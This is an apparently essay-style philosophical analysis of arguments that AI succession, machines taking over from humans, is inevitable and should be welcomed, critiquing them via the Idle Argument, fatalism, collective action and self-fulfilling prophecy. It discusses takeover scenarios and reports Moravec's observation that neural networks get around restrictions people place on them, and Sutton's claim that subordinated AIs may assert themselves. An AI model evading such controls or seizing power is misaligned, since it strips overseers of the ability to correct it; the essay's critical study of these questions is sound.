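# Self-fulfilling inevitability and defeatism in arguments for welcoming AI successors

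## The prudential argument for welcoming AI successors

AI succession is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will replace humans as the beings who hold most power over the future. The term covers futures in which humans die out and futures in which they live on, perhaps in comfort, while machines make the important decisions. Roboticists and computer scientists have written about the prospect since at least the 1970s, and by 2026 some AI developers thought it was close. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to eventually rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any longer, and he feared extinction more than disempowerment.

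Some writers draw practical advice from the same expectation. They reason that if AI systems will take over no matter what people do, people are better off accepting succession and preparing for it than resisting it. This prudential case for welcome appeals to the interests of the humans who would lose power, and it doesn't depend on the machines deserving that power. The advice competes with pauses in AI development, regulation, and alignment work, which is research meant to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and remain correctable by them. "Preventive effort" here means all three, since they might keep succession from happening.

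### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the most prominent advocate of accepting succession. He invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about succession, and Sutton answered with a four-step argument.

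Sutton's argument has four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that could prevail everywhere, and people have reached no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power over time. Sutton said that all four "seem clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them.

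The steps depend on one another. If humanity could decide as a body, it could learn how to build a superintelligence and still choose not to build one. The political step rules this out, because when nobody can decide for everyone, one group's restraint does not bind another. Sutton leaves this link implicit. Without the step about power, the argument would establish only that superintelligent machines will exist, and a machine that did as people told it would be a tool, not a successor.

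Sutton calls succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable, where augmented humans are people whose abilities AI has extended. He would therefore be right if such people ran the world, even if AI systems had not taken over from humans. In a 2023 remark quoted by the newsletter Turing Post, he had described the two as stages, with technologically enhanced humans first and AIs after them. He considers the transfer of power inevitable but allows that it may turn out well or badly, which is why he has advice to give.

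Sutton has given much the same advice since 2023. In *Import AI 340*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Sutton's talk "AI Succession", in which Sutton expected that humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for itself if it managed the transition carefully. Clark placed him among those who think AI is inevitable and that people might as well get along with it. According to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton proposed at a Toronto conference the same year that humans should not resist the rise of AI, partly because AI agents held in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as successors. He excluded systems such as self-driving cars from the autonomy he had in mind.

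Sutton also makes the inference in one sentence of *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, where he writes that AI can be seen as an inevitable step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. The recommendation depends on seeing AI as inevitable. On 11 September 2025, he took a Shanghai audience through the four steps and finished with the same call to embrace the outcome, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

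Patel asked Sutton what acceptance commits a person to. A Russian in the 1900s, Patel said, might have agreed that the tsar governed badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton answered that people should try to make the future good but recognise how little of it they control. He added that those who insist on their own version of the global future come into conflict with people who want a different one. Patel then brought up parents, who may not plan their children's careers but do try to give them sound values. Sutton questioned whether any values are universal, but he went along with the comparison, on the condition that change be voluntary rather than imposed.

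That condition is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because a change that people may refuse might not happen. Sutton could reply that each person may refuse the change and the balance of power will still shift, much as one village can decline to industrialise in an industrial country.

### What Moravec wrote

Hans Moravec, a roboticist long at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument decades earlier. Later accounts tend to quote his most sweeping lines. Wright's (2026) *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, for example, opens with his 1987 declaration, "This is the end". Moravec's own texts are more specific, and his position varies between them.

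Moravec (1978) asked in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* why any sane human would not delay intelligent machines for as long as possible. He answered that societies compete, and those that embrace automation grow richer and outlast those that do not. If the United States alone halted technological development, he argued, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind the decision would count for nothing. He called a worldwide halt an "evil and unlikely miracle". He argued that a humanity that gave up progress would almost certainly die out, because sooner or later it would meet a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster that it lacked the means to survive.

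The point about competition, that a country gains nothing by stopping alone, belongs to the prudential case. The point about extinction does not, because it is a reason for humanity to carry on even if it *could* stop. Moravec thought the machines would take human culture with them into space, and that people should rejoice. For readers who resented being upstaged by their creations, he proposed that a robot surgeon could transfer a human mind into a computer one small clump of neurons at a time, an idea that anticipates Sutton's augmented humans.

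Wright finds the competitive argument in the AI industry today, with China in place of the Soviet Union, and thinks it assumes that superintelligence is historically inevitable. But the argument requires only that the rival would continue if one's own side stopped, and an agreement that bound both sides would remove that reason to continue.

Moravec's bleakest-sounding line, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, describes a human race swept away by cultural change and "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, opens with it. But another passage, included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* *Mind Children*, has a quite different emphasis. In it, Moravec wrote that humans have acquired partial sight, unlike evolution, which is blind, and that they can choose goals, stick to them through short-term losses,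 and guide the process that made them.

Moravec's fullest plan for living alongside successors depends on controlling them. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagined a world around 2050 in which fully automated companies do the essential work and their taxes pay for the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Humans vote on the tax laws and robots have no vote. Each company has laws built into its software and no desire to break them, and law-abiding companies act together against any that do. People who want to turn themselves into something much stronger must give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Most of this is regulation, and the built-in laws come close to what alignment researchers try to achieve. Moravec did not expect the arrangement to protect everyone for ever. Machines and former humans in space would redesign themselves freely,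 and he thought they might routinely consume people who stayed too long on Earth.

A year later he told *Wired* magazine that progress is inflicted on people, as natural evolution is. In the same interview, which Elon University preserves in a database of old predictions, he insisted that he only wanted to give people a choice. They could buy a housecleaning robot or not, and then a cleverer one or not, though he expected them to keep buying. This is one way to reconcile voluntary change with inevitability, since many freely made purchases can add up to a result nobody voted for.

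By 2026 Moravec, aged 77, had lost faith in the controls. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a rare interview with him, reports his view that people will have to make way for the machines in any case, and that no species lasts for ever. He had assumed that engineers would write a robot's every motive into its software. He came to doubt the controls because today's neural networks develop their abilities from data instead, and he had noticed how they get around the restrictions that people place on them. This is the closest Moravec comes to saying that succession will happen whatever people do. But he bases it on a judgement about how well alignment methods work at present, and better methods could overturn that judgement.

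### The argument in numbered premises

Assembled from these statements, the prudential case runs as follows.

1. Succession will happen whatever people now do.
2. Resisting what will happen anyway adds cost and conflict.
3. Accepting it early improves the terms on which humans live through it.
4. So people should welcome succession and drop preventive effort.

Neither Sutton nor Moravec sets the argument out like this. Both assert something close to its opening inevitability premise, though "whatever people now do" is stronger than Sutton's wording. His steps are largely predictions about what people will do: they will fail to agree, will continue their research and will not stop. The founders of the start-up Mechanize have argued similarly about the automation of work.

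Sutton warns that resistance is dangerous because AIs in an inferior position may assert themselves and people who try to dictate the future will fight one another over it. Moravec argues that a country that stops developing AI while its rivals continue will suffer for it. Neither shows that every form of resistance has these consequences. An agreement among rivals to stop would avoid the harm Moravec describes, and research into making machines correctable need not lead people to fight over the future.

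The claim that early acceptance improves the terms is mostly a reconstruction. In Clark's summary, Sutton makes the comfortable retirement depend on managing the transition carefully, which is different from accepting it early. But the argument needs the claim about early acceptance, because if people could resist for thirty years and then accept on equally good terms, they would have no prudential reason to accept now. Moravec's 1994 plan even suggests the reverse, since his pensioners live well because human voters have kept control of taxes and the law.

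Sutton supports only part of the conclusion that people should drop preventive effort. He tells people to embrace succession and not to resist it, and he opposes centralised control based on fear, which counts against most pauses and much regulation. But he has also agreed that people should try to make the future good, and he did not object when Patel compared this to teaching children general principles. The conclusion also contradicts Moravec's 1994 position outright.

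A defender can use this to improve the argument. In the improved version, people should move their effort from preventing succession to preparing for it. They should stop trying to keep humans in charge but continue whatever alignment work makes the successors decent. This position is more attractive and closer to what Sutton has said. It still depends on the inevitability premise, though, because if prevention had a real chance of working, moving effort away from it would lower that chance.

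### Welcoming succession for its own sake

Other people make a value case for welcoming succession. They think it would be good in itself, and worth bringing about even if humanity could avoid it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec used in 1994. Faggella means a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people ought to want it, rather than themselves, to steer the future. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs which inherit human laughter, law and friendship are literally humanity's descendants, because he counts as "genes" whatever codes for behaviour, including culture. He adds that natural selection does not favour those who fight their descendants. Hanson's argument does not depend on succession being inevitable. He complains that fear held back nuclear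 energy and genetic engineering and urges people not to let it hold back AI, which assumes that it could.

Some people believe that AI succession is inevitable without believing that it is good. Teslo's laboratory employee accepted that superintelligence was unstoppable but took no pleasure in what he thought would follow. Sutton believes that succession is both inevitable and good. He told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, and urged Patel's listeners to be proud of a great transition in the universe. He is also helping to bring it about through Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If Sutton stopped believing that succession was inevitable, he would still have a reason to welcome it, whereas someone who had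 accepted it only on prudential grounds would not.

Current usage blurs the difference between the prudential case and the value case. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from the news site Vox that describes only the value case: "AI successionists" regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Torres objects to the label because it hides a larger group who would also like to see biological humans superseded, but by transformed versions of themselves.

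### How preventive effort could work

A pause temporarily stops or slows the development of more capable AI. Hanson argued against a 2023 petition for a six-month moratorium on certain kinds of AI research, and against the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown among the leading laboratories, and Wright reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. A pause works against Sutton's prediction that development will continue past the human level. A short pause only delays succession, unless people use the time to put something more lasting in place. A worldwide shutdown would prevent succession for as long as it held, but it would require a collective decision of the kind Sutton says humanity is in no position to make.

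Through regulation, a government can require tests before a company releases a system, forbid some systems altogether, or restrict what AI may own, operate or decide. Restrictions of this last kind target the final step in Sutton's argument, from intelligence to power. Intelligence alone does not give a system a vote, a bank account or command of an army. People and institutions grant these, and laws can prohibit them from doing so. Moravec relied on the same point when he denied his robots the vote. But such laws are hard to enforce against a system that can outwit the enforcers.

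Alignment work challenges the same step by shaping the machine's objectives. If engineers can make those objectives match what people value, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell frames the problem, the system may be far more intelligent than any human and have no inclination to take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could stay in control of a world full of superior intelligences, provided the machines served human goals and humans could still change those goals. Alignment can prevent a succession that people do not want, but it does not rule out every kind of succession. Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

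Alignment research, legislation and talks between rival governments about a pause all depend on people who think these efforts might succeed. Someone convinced by the inevitability premise has little reason to choose alignment research over a better-paid job, spend a legislative session on a bill, or send negotiators. If the premise convinces enough people, these efforts will not happen, and AI systems will take over much as the argument predicted. The objection to the prudential case is that its first premise may be true only because people accept the argument.

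## What it means to call succession inevitable

The objection that belief in succession helps to cause it works against only some kinds of inevitability, because expecting an event can sometimes help cause it, as with a bank failure, but has no effect on events like the sunrise. The word "inevitable" has at least four meanings in this debate, and writers often give evidence for one and draw conclusions from another.

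### Four meanings

Calling an event inevitable can mean that it is certain to happen eventually, as one's own death is. The blogger Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, thinks that much talk of inevitable superintelligence relies on this meaning. He points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including human extinction, if only for thermodynamic reasons. Even if people are right that humans will not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, it does not follow that anyone should build a superintelligence today, just as the certainty of dying someday does not give a person a reason to die this afternoon.

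A defender of the prudential case can answer that people who know they will die write wills. Knowing that something will eventually happen is a good reason to prepare for it, and the improved version of the argument recommends preparation. But people who write wills also see doctors to postpone death, and postponing succession can also be prudent. A forty-year-old who cares mainly about her own lifetime would get nearly everything she wants from a sixty-year delay.

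Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", meaning certain within *n* years. The death of a ninety-year-old is 40-inevitable but not 1-inevitable, since medicine can still affect whether it happens within a year. In Borretti's example, someone might claim that artificial general intelligence is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Such a claim needs evidence about the present. The usual long-run argument is that machines improve faster than brains, and that what is smart, fast and cheap eventually outcompetes what is not. Borretti finds this reasonable, but it doesn't establish a value of *n*. He rejects the dated claims because so few people and firms can move the frontier of AI. By his count there are effectively two such companies, both in one city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars on each small advance. This is a good reason to think a handful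 of decisions could change the date, but a weaker reason to think anyone will make them.

The sunrise is certain in a stronger sense, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Saying the same of succession means comparing its probability under different courses of action. Let p(R) be the probability of succession if humanity makes a serious effort to prevent it, and p(W) the probability if humanity welcomes it instead. Succession is inevitable in this sense only if both p(R) and p(W) are close to 1.

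When a bank run is certain, it is certain because of what people can be expected to choose. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so no bank can repay everyone at once. If a rumour convinces depositors that others are about to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, and an onlooker can predict the collapse with great confidence. Yet the bank would survive if depositors left their money in, and they usually do when a government guarantees it.

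An outcome can be nearly certain in this way while p(R) is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of succession is 40 per cent if humanity makes a serious effort to prevent it and 99 per cent if humanity welcomes it, and that humanity has a 5 per cent chance of making the effort. The overall probability is then 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 96 per cent. A forecaster would be right to call succession nearly certain, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that effort was useless, since effort would lower the risk by 59 percentage points.

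The prudential case requires "inevitable" to mean that succession will happen whatever people now do, as the sun will rise. Otherwise, its first premise gives no reason to think resistance futile. Most of the evidence its defenders offer does not support inevitability in this sense. Sutton's steps and Moravec's argument from competition are largely about choices. Appeals to evolution, or to the long history of ever more capable machines, support at most the claim that succession will happen eventually.

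The founders of the start-up Mechanize conflate two of the meanings within a few lines. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025), a reply to them, quotes their claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". They attribute this to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Physical constraints limit what people can build, and perhaps the order in which they can build it, but they don't make anyone build it. Incentives push people to build, but only by influencing their choices.

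The encyclopedia entry *determinism in history* distinguishes at least three fundamentally different senses in which writers have called events necessary. The oldest is fate, an agency outside history that settles what happens in it. Hardly anyone in the AI debate believes in such an agency, but some participants reason as if they did, a mistake that ancient philosophers had already identified.

### The Idle Argument

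In 44 BC Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), set out what Greek philosophers called the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument. It concerns a sick man who wonders whether to send for a doctor:

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
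4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarked that anyone who followed this reasoning would do nothing for the rest of his life. He also noticed that the argument is no better or worse without the word "fate", since it can start from the premise that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

The best-known reply came from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. He believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not answer by denying it. Instead he distinguished between simple and compound fated events. A simple event is fated whatever the person does. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, for example, he will die that day regardless of his actions. A compound event is fated together with other events it depends on, which Chrysippus called "confatal". Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman,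 and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. The patient's recovery may be a compound event too. If he is going to recover because a doctor treats him, the visit is as fated as the recovery, and it would be foolish to cancel it.

Keith Seddon, a scholar of Stoicism quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, asks in what sense the patient exercised free will if earlier causes made him call the doctor. Carneades, a sceptic who lived after Chrysippus, raised much the same objection. According to Cicero, he argued that if earlier causes fix everything then nothing is in our power, that some things plainly are in our power, and that fate therefore does not govern everything. Chrysippus had an answer of sorts, which was that events prompt a person but his own character determines what he does, just as a push starts a cylinder moving but its shape makes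 it roll.

The dispute over free will is still open, but the patient can decide whether to call the doctor without settling it. Seddon asks whether the patient deserves credit for calling, while the Idle Argument is about whether calling does any good, and Chrysippus was right that it can.

People were still making the argument long after the Stoics. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) identifies it with a modern argument that philosophers still discuss, and Londoners rediscovered it during the bombing of the Second World War. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, gives their version. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him tonight or it isn't. If it is, his precautions won't work, and if it isn't, he doesn't need them. Some people applied this to individual bombs, saying that a bomb either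 "had my number on it" or did not.

Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept this argument, and he asks where it fails. Some philosophers reject its first step. They say that "you will be killed tonight" is not yet either true or false, which is close to what Epicurus argued. Dummett thinks this doesn't help, because the fatalist can start again by saying that the statement will either *become* true or become false.

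The argument goes wrong at the words "whether or not". Suppose the man will in fact die tonight. It follows trivially that he will die, whatever else is true, but not that he would *still* die if he went to the shelter. He may be about to die precisely because he listened to the fatalist and went back to bed. The shelter would be useless only if he would die even after going there, and the fact that he will die doesn't establish that.

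A parallel argument about AI would be that machines either will take over or won't, so alignment work is either ineffective or unnecessary. Sutton instead gives political and technical reasons for his forecast, and the forecast may be correct. But "succession will happen" does not imply "succession would happen even if we tried to prevent it", and a reader who infers the second from the first makes the same mistake as the man who went back to bed.

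### Why determinism does not make effort useless

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Many people take it to imply fatalism, the view that an outcome will come about no matter what anyone does. (Dummett uses "fatalism" more broadly, for the view that all purposeful action is pointless.) If the past and the laws of nature already fix whether machines will rule the world, it can seem that nothing anyone does now could matter.

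Suppose that determinism is true and that the man in London survives the raid. The siren wakes and frightens him, so he runs to the shelter, and a bomb destroys his empty bedroom. The past determined both that he would run and that he would survive, but he still survived *because* he ran. He would have died if he had stayed in bed. Determinism gives no reason to deny this, since regular causal laws are what make it true.

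Determinism is the view that one past leads to one future, whereas fatalism is the view that many different actions would lead to the same future. In a deterministic world, people's decisions are among the causes of what happens, and the outcome can be extremely sensitive to them. Cicero made part of this point when he wrote that people who call future truths unchangeable are only explaining what words mean. If it is true that something will happen, then it will happen, but we can't infer from this whether a different decision would have prevented it.

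Fatalism about a particular outcome doesn't require determinism either. A gambler who plays roulette for long enough will lose his money whichever numbers come up, even though chance governs every spin. So a defender of the inevitability premise can accept everything said here about doctors and air raids and still hold that succession, like the gambler's ruin, is an outcome that many different histories lead to.

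That position is coherent and could be true, but its defender must show that it holds for each option. Succession would have to follow even if rival governments agreed to stop, even if the law denied machines any power to make decisions, and even if engineers learned to build systems that stay correctable. The gambler shows why each option needs checking, since nothing about the wheel prevents him from going home.

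### Inevitable because people will do it

Marxists had to think hard about this problem, because they had predicted a revolution and were also trying to start one. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels call the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024) lists this line among the critics' favourite examples of Marx's determinism. The Marxist writer John Molyneux asks why anyone should fight for socialism if it is inevitable.

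The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that an outcome can be certain and still depend entirely on human action, because the action is certain too. His *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) holds that revolution is inevitable because of what people, being rational, are bound to do, and not in spite of it (sentence quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*, 2022). On this view, there would be no revolution if the workers stayed at home, but they are certain to act because they have good reason to. Cohen returned to the subject in an essay called "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency".

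*Marxism and Inevitability*, a socialist reply to Marx's critics, gives a more everyday example. If the Moscow Dynamos played a hastily assembled village football team, their victory would be inevitable because they are highly trained athletes, even though the villagers can kick a ball perfectly well. One might add that the victory still depends on the Dynamos playing. If they took the forecast as a reason not to play, the village would win.

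The Russian Marxist G. V. Plekhanov had made the same point with arithmetic in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898). In his example, an event will occur once a certain sum of circumstances, *S*, is in place. A supporter is pleased to hear this, stops working and waits for the event. But *S* included his own work, *a*. Without it the sum is only *S* − *a*, and the event may come later, less fully, or not at all. It arrives on schedule only if somebody else supplies an equal effort, *b*.

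Succession, if it is coming, would depend on human actions in a way that a sunrise does not. Engineers would have to train the systems, investors would have to pay for them, and governments would have to let machines take over one responsibility after another. Even if a forecaster were sure that all of these people would do their part, their work would still be what brought succession about. They could not excuse that work by saying that succession was coming anyway, because as a group they would be the reason it was coming.

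An individual builder has the better excuse that someone else would do the job. Mechanize's founders make this excuse when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it. In Plekhanov's terms, they claim that *b* equals *a*. Drago doubts that people in AI are so easy to replace. He writes that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add another half billion before the man accepted, which a company would not do if talent were plentiful. The story is good evidence that some individuals affect who builds the technology first and how soon. It is weaker evidence that the technology would never arrive without them, since a company in a race will pay a great deal for a few months' lead.

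Anyone who predicts succession on the basis of human choices is also predicting that too few people will resist it, or that they will resist badly. That prediction may be sound, but it is about the same people the prudential case advises, and they can read it and decide to act otherwise.

Cohen's answer fits AI less well in one respect, because his workers want the revolution, whereas many of the people who would help to bring about succession do not want it. The AI executive who would rather stop, but expects a rival to continue, resembles the depositor who would rather leave his money in the bank. According to Wolff, critics complained that Cohen's account of economic progress took too little notice of such collective action problems, in which each person's sensible choice leads to a result that suits nobody. These problems are the main reason to expect AI succession, although for a Marxist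 they are a reason to doubt that the predicted future will arrive.

Cohen also became less sure of the theory after he had finished defending it. Wolff reports that he came to think he did not know how to tell whether it was true, though he did not come to think it was false. The same doubt may apply to forecasts that derive the course of history from what rational people are bound to do.

### "I cannot stop it" and "we cannot stop it"

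An engineer who says that quitting would change nothing may well be right. Many people say the same of humanity as a whole, often without noticing that this is a different claim.

Suppose ten neighbours live behind a weak river bank, and the river will flood tonight unless at least seven of them fill sandbags. None of them expects much of the others, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of turning up. The probability that seven or more will come is less than one in a thousand, so a forecaster can call the flood practically certain. One neighbour's work makes the difference only if exactly six of the other nine come, which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent. Each neighbour would therefore be very nearly right to say "I cannot stop it", but wrong to say "We cannot stop it", because there are ten of them and only seven are needed.

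Now suppose that each neighbour has a 70 per cent chance of turning up. The village escapes the flood about 65 times in 100, and any one person's chance of being decisive rises to about 27 per cent, even though the river is the same. Each neighbour's power to affect the outcome depends on what the others are likely to do, so one person's sense of futility is weak evidence of what a group could achieve.

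Whether "I cannot stop it" is a good reason therefore depends on whether the advice is for one person or a group. A neighbour who is sure that the others will stay at home does better to carry his furniture upstairs, but telling all ten neighbours at a village meeting to do the same would be terrible advice. The prudential case is also advice to a group, since Sutton tells audiences in several countries what people in general should do. Each person could achieve little alone, but it does not follow that people in general should drop preventive effort.

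Sutton has a serious reply, because the first of his four steps is, in effect, that there is no meeting at which everyone could decide together. On this view, a group can really do something only if its members have some way of getting themselves to do it. It is therefore misleading to say that "we" could stop AI merely because some combination of eight billion separate decisions would stop it. In the same sense, the drivers in a traffic jam could all get home on time if each left at the right moment.

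This is correct about what a group can do at a given moment, and it makes the inevitability premise much more plausible, but it also changes the premise. The neighbours who cannot meet tonight may be able to set up a telephone list before the next flood, and "we have no way to coordinate" is a much less permanent obstacle than "nothing we did would work". Stopping the most advanced AI development also does not require a decision by everyone on Earth. If Borretti is right that only the United States and China are in the race, the group whose agreement matters most is small. He thinks the two could cooperate, since both are governed by human beings and neither gains from destroying itself. A sceptic will reply that they have not done so, and that objection should be judged against the record of earlier attempts to restrain technologies. But this is a disagreement about diplomacy, and anyone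 who takes part in it has already conceded that succession is not inevitable in the way the sunrise is.

### Why campaign for the inevitable?

Believers in inevitable succession give talks, write manifestos and found companies. Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, finds this suspicious because he thinks people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would have no need to do anything for it. He named "technocalvinism" after the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before each person's birth whether to save or damn them, yet "preached incessantly" to convert people. Marx, in Drago's account, similarly declared revolution a law of history and then wrote a famous pamphlet to start one. Drago concludes that Mechanize insists on inevitability because it is recruiting and needs engineers to believe that they may as well join.

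Rudolf Stammler, a German philosopher of law, had made the same complaint about Marxists in the nineteenth century. He observed that nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov replied that human action is not among the causes of an eclipse, so a plan to assist one could arise "only in a lunatic asylum". But human action is among the causes of a revolution, and a revolutionary may regard his own campaigning as one of the events that make it certain. Calvinists could say the same of sermons, if God had decided to save people by means of preachers, and the reasoning matches Chrysippus's example of the doctor. Plekhanov also gives an example that counts against Drago's suggestion that believers ought to be idle. He says the Puritans, who believed in predestination, were more energetic than any other party in seventeenth-century England.

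Drago is also a little unfair to Marx. In *Is Marxism deterministic?*, Gasper points out that the *Manifesto* allows class struggle a second ending, "the common ruin of the contending classes", and he treats its talk of inevitability as a rhetorical flourish meant to spur readers on. This reading makes Marx more consistent, but it also tends to support Drago's suspicion about the purpose of such talk. Drago is recruiting too, since his company builds AI meant to keep people economically useful and his essay ends by urging talented engineers to consider such projects.

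Someone who campaigns for AI succession can sincerely believe it is inevitable, but the campaigning suggests which kind of inevitability he believes in. He has a strong reason to recruit engineers if he thinks machines will take over because engineers will build them, but no reason if he thinks machines will take over whatever anyone does.

The campaigning also makes sense if someone is certain that a thing will happen but cares when it happens and on what terms. A woman who knows that her elderly father will die may still campaign hard for better hospitals. Mechanize's founders partly hold this view. They want to hasten full automation, which implies that people can affect its date. In a passage quoted by Drago, they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", though they think humanity cannot forgo the technology. Sutton also cares about the terms, since he hopes for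 a carefully managed transition.

This reply clears the campaigners of inconsistency, but it weakens the prudential case. Pauses affect when succession happens, while regulation and alignment work affect its terms, including whether people can still correct the machines that hold power. If effort can bring succession forward by ten years, it is hard to see why effort could never delay it by ten, and for people alive now a long enough delay is as good as prevention.

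The defender's best answer is that speeding up AI development is easier than slowing it down. One extra laboratory can speed things up on its own, whereas a slowdown has to include every laboratory near the front. That is true, and it gives the advocates of haste a real advantage. But it only makes delay difficult, as saving the village was, because both depend on enough people taking part.

Plekhanov also considered strong-minded people who oppose an event and become convinced that it is inevitable. He thought that some of them fight harder out of despair, while others slacken. He took their slackening as a sign of how strong the forces behind the event already were, and also as one more circumstance in the event's favour.

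## How a belief can bring about what it predicts

Plekhanov's discouraged opponents help bring about the event they have stopped resisting. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave such processes their current name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained them with a story about a bank.

### Merton's bank and Popper's oracle

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's definition, begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people into new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". His example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is in good health, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the run has made the rumour true.

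The definition requires the belief to start out false. Millingville's bank would have stayed open for years without the rumour. But once the bank has closed, whoever started the rumour can cite the closure as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error". He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' predictions.

The philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for a broader idea, the influence of a prediction on the event predicted. He explains in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he chose the name because the oracle's prophecy plays a large part in its own fulfilment. The oracle warns Laius that his son will kill him, so Laius has the baby abandoned, and Oedipus grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel on the road. For a time Popper thought that this effect separated the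 social sciences from the natural sciences, but he gave up that view because in biology, too, expectations help to bring about what is expected.

The Oedipus myth is awkward for critics of defeatism because Laius brings about his own death by trying to prevent it. Sutton similarly warns that AIs may assert themselves against people who hold them down. A belief that succession is coming could therefore make it more likely by leading people to resist clumsily, as well as by leading them to give up. Anyone who shows that the belief has this effect must still show which behaviour causes it.

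### Stricter definitions

Later philosophers of science tried to say exactly when a prediction affects its own truth. Roger Buck, writing in 1963, called such predictions "reflexive" and set four conditions, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, examines:

1. If the prediction had been public instead of private, or private instead of public, its truth or falsity would have been different.
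2. People needed the publicity (or the secrecy) to form the beliefs that mattered.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the predictor, the audience or whoever calls the prediction reflexive.

The last condition does not fit talk of AI succession well. A campaigner who calls succession inevitable in order to recruit engineers will not be surprised when they join him, so his prediction counts as reflexive only if someone else is surprised.

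George Romanos proposed a simpler test in 1973, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps cause it to come true or false. Harel thinks this test counts too many predictions as reflexive. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because they think it will interest their readers, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. No editor believed the prediction or considered whether it was right. The objection to the prudential case needs Buck's requirement of belief, because it concerns people who give up on prevention when they are convinced that it will fail.

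Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found another gap in Romanos's definition. Romanos counted a prediction as self-fulfilling if spreading it was sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the event, even if the event would have happened anyway. But if a rumour starts a run on a bank that was about to close for other reasons, the rumour has not fulfilled itself. Kopec's strict version therefore requires that publishing the prediction *switch* the outcome from what it would otherwise have been. A defender of the prudential case can grant that defeatism would be enough to produce succession and still deny that humanity would have avoided it by being more hopeful.

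In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) sets two criteria for such a prophecy. First, the belief must lead to behaviour that causes the outcome, which Biggs tests by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Second, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand this sequence and think their belief simply reflects the facts. For example, a teacher who expects great things of a pupil may teach her better, then attribute her good marks to talent. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the drivers know why the rule holds.

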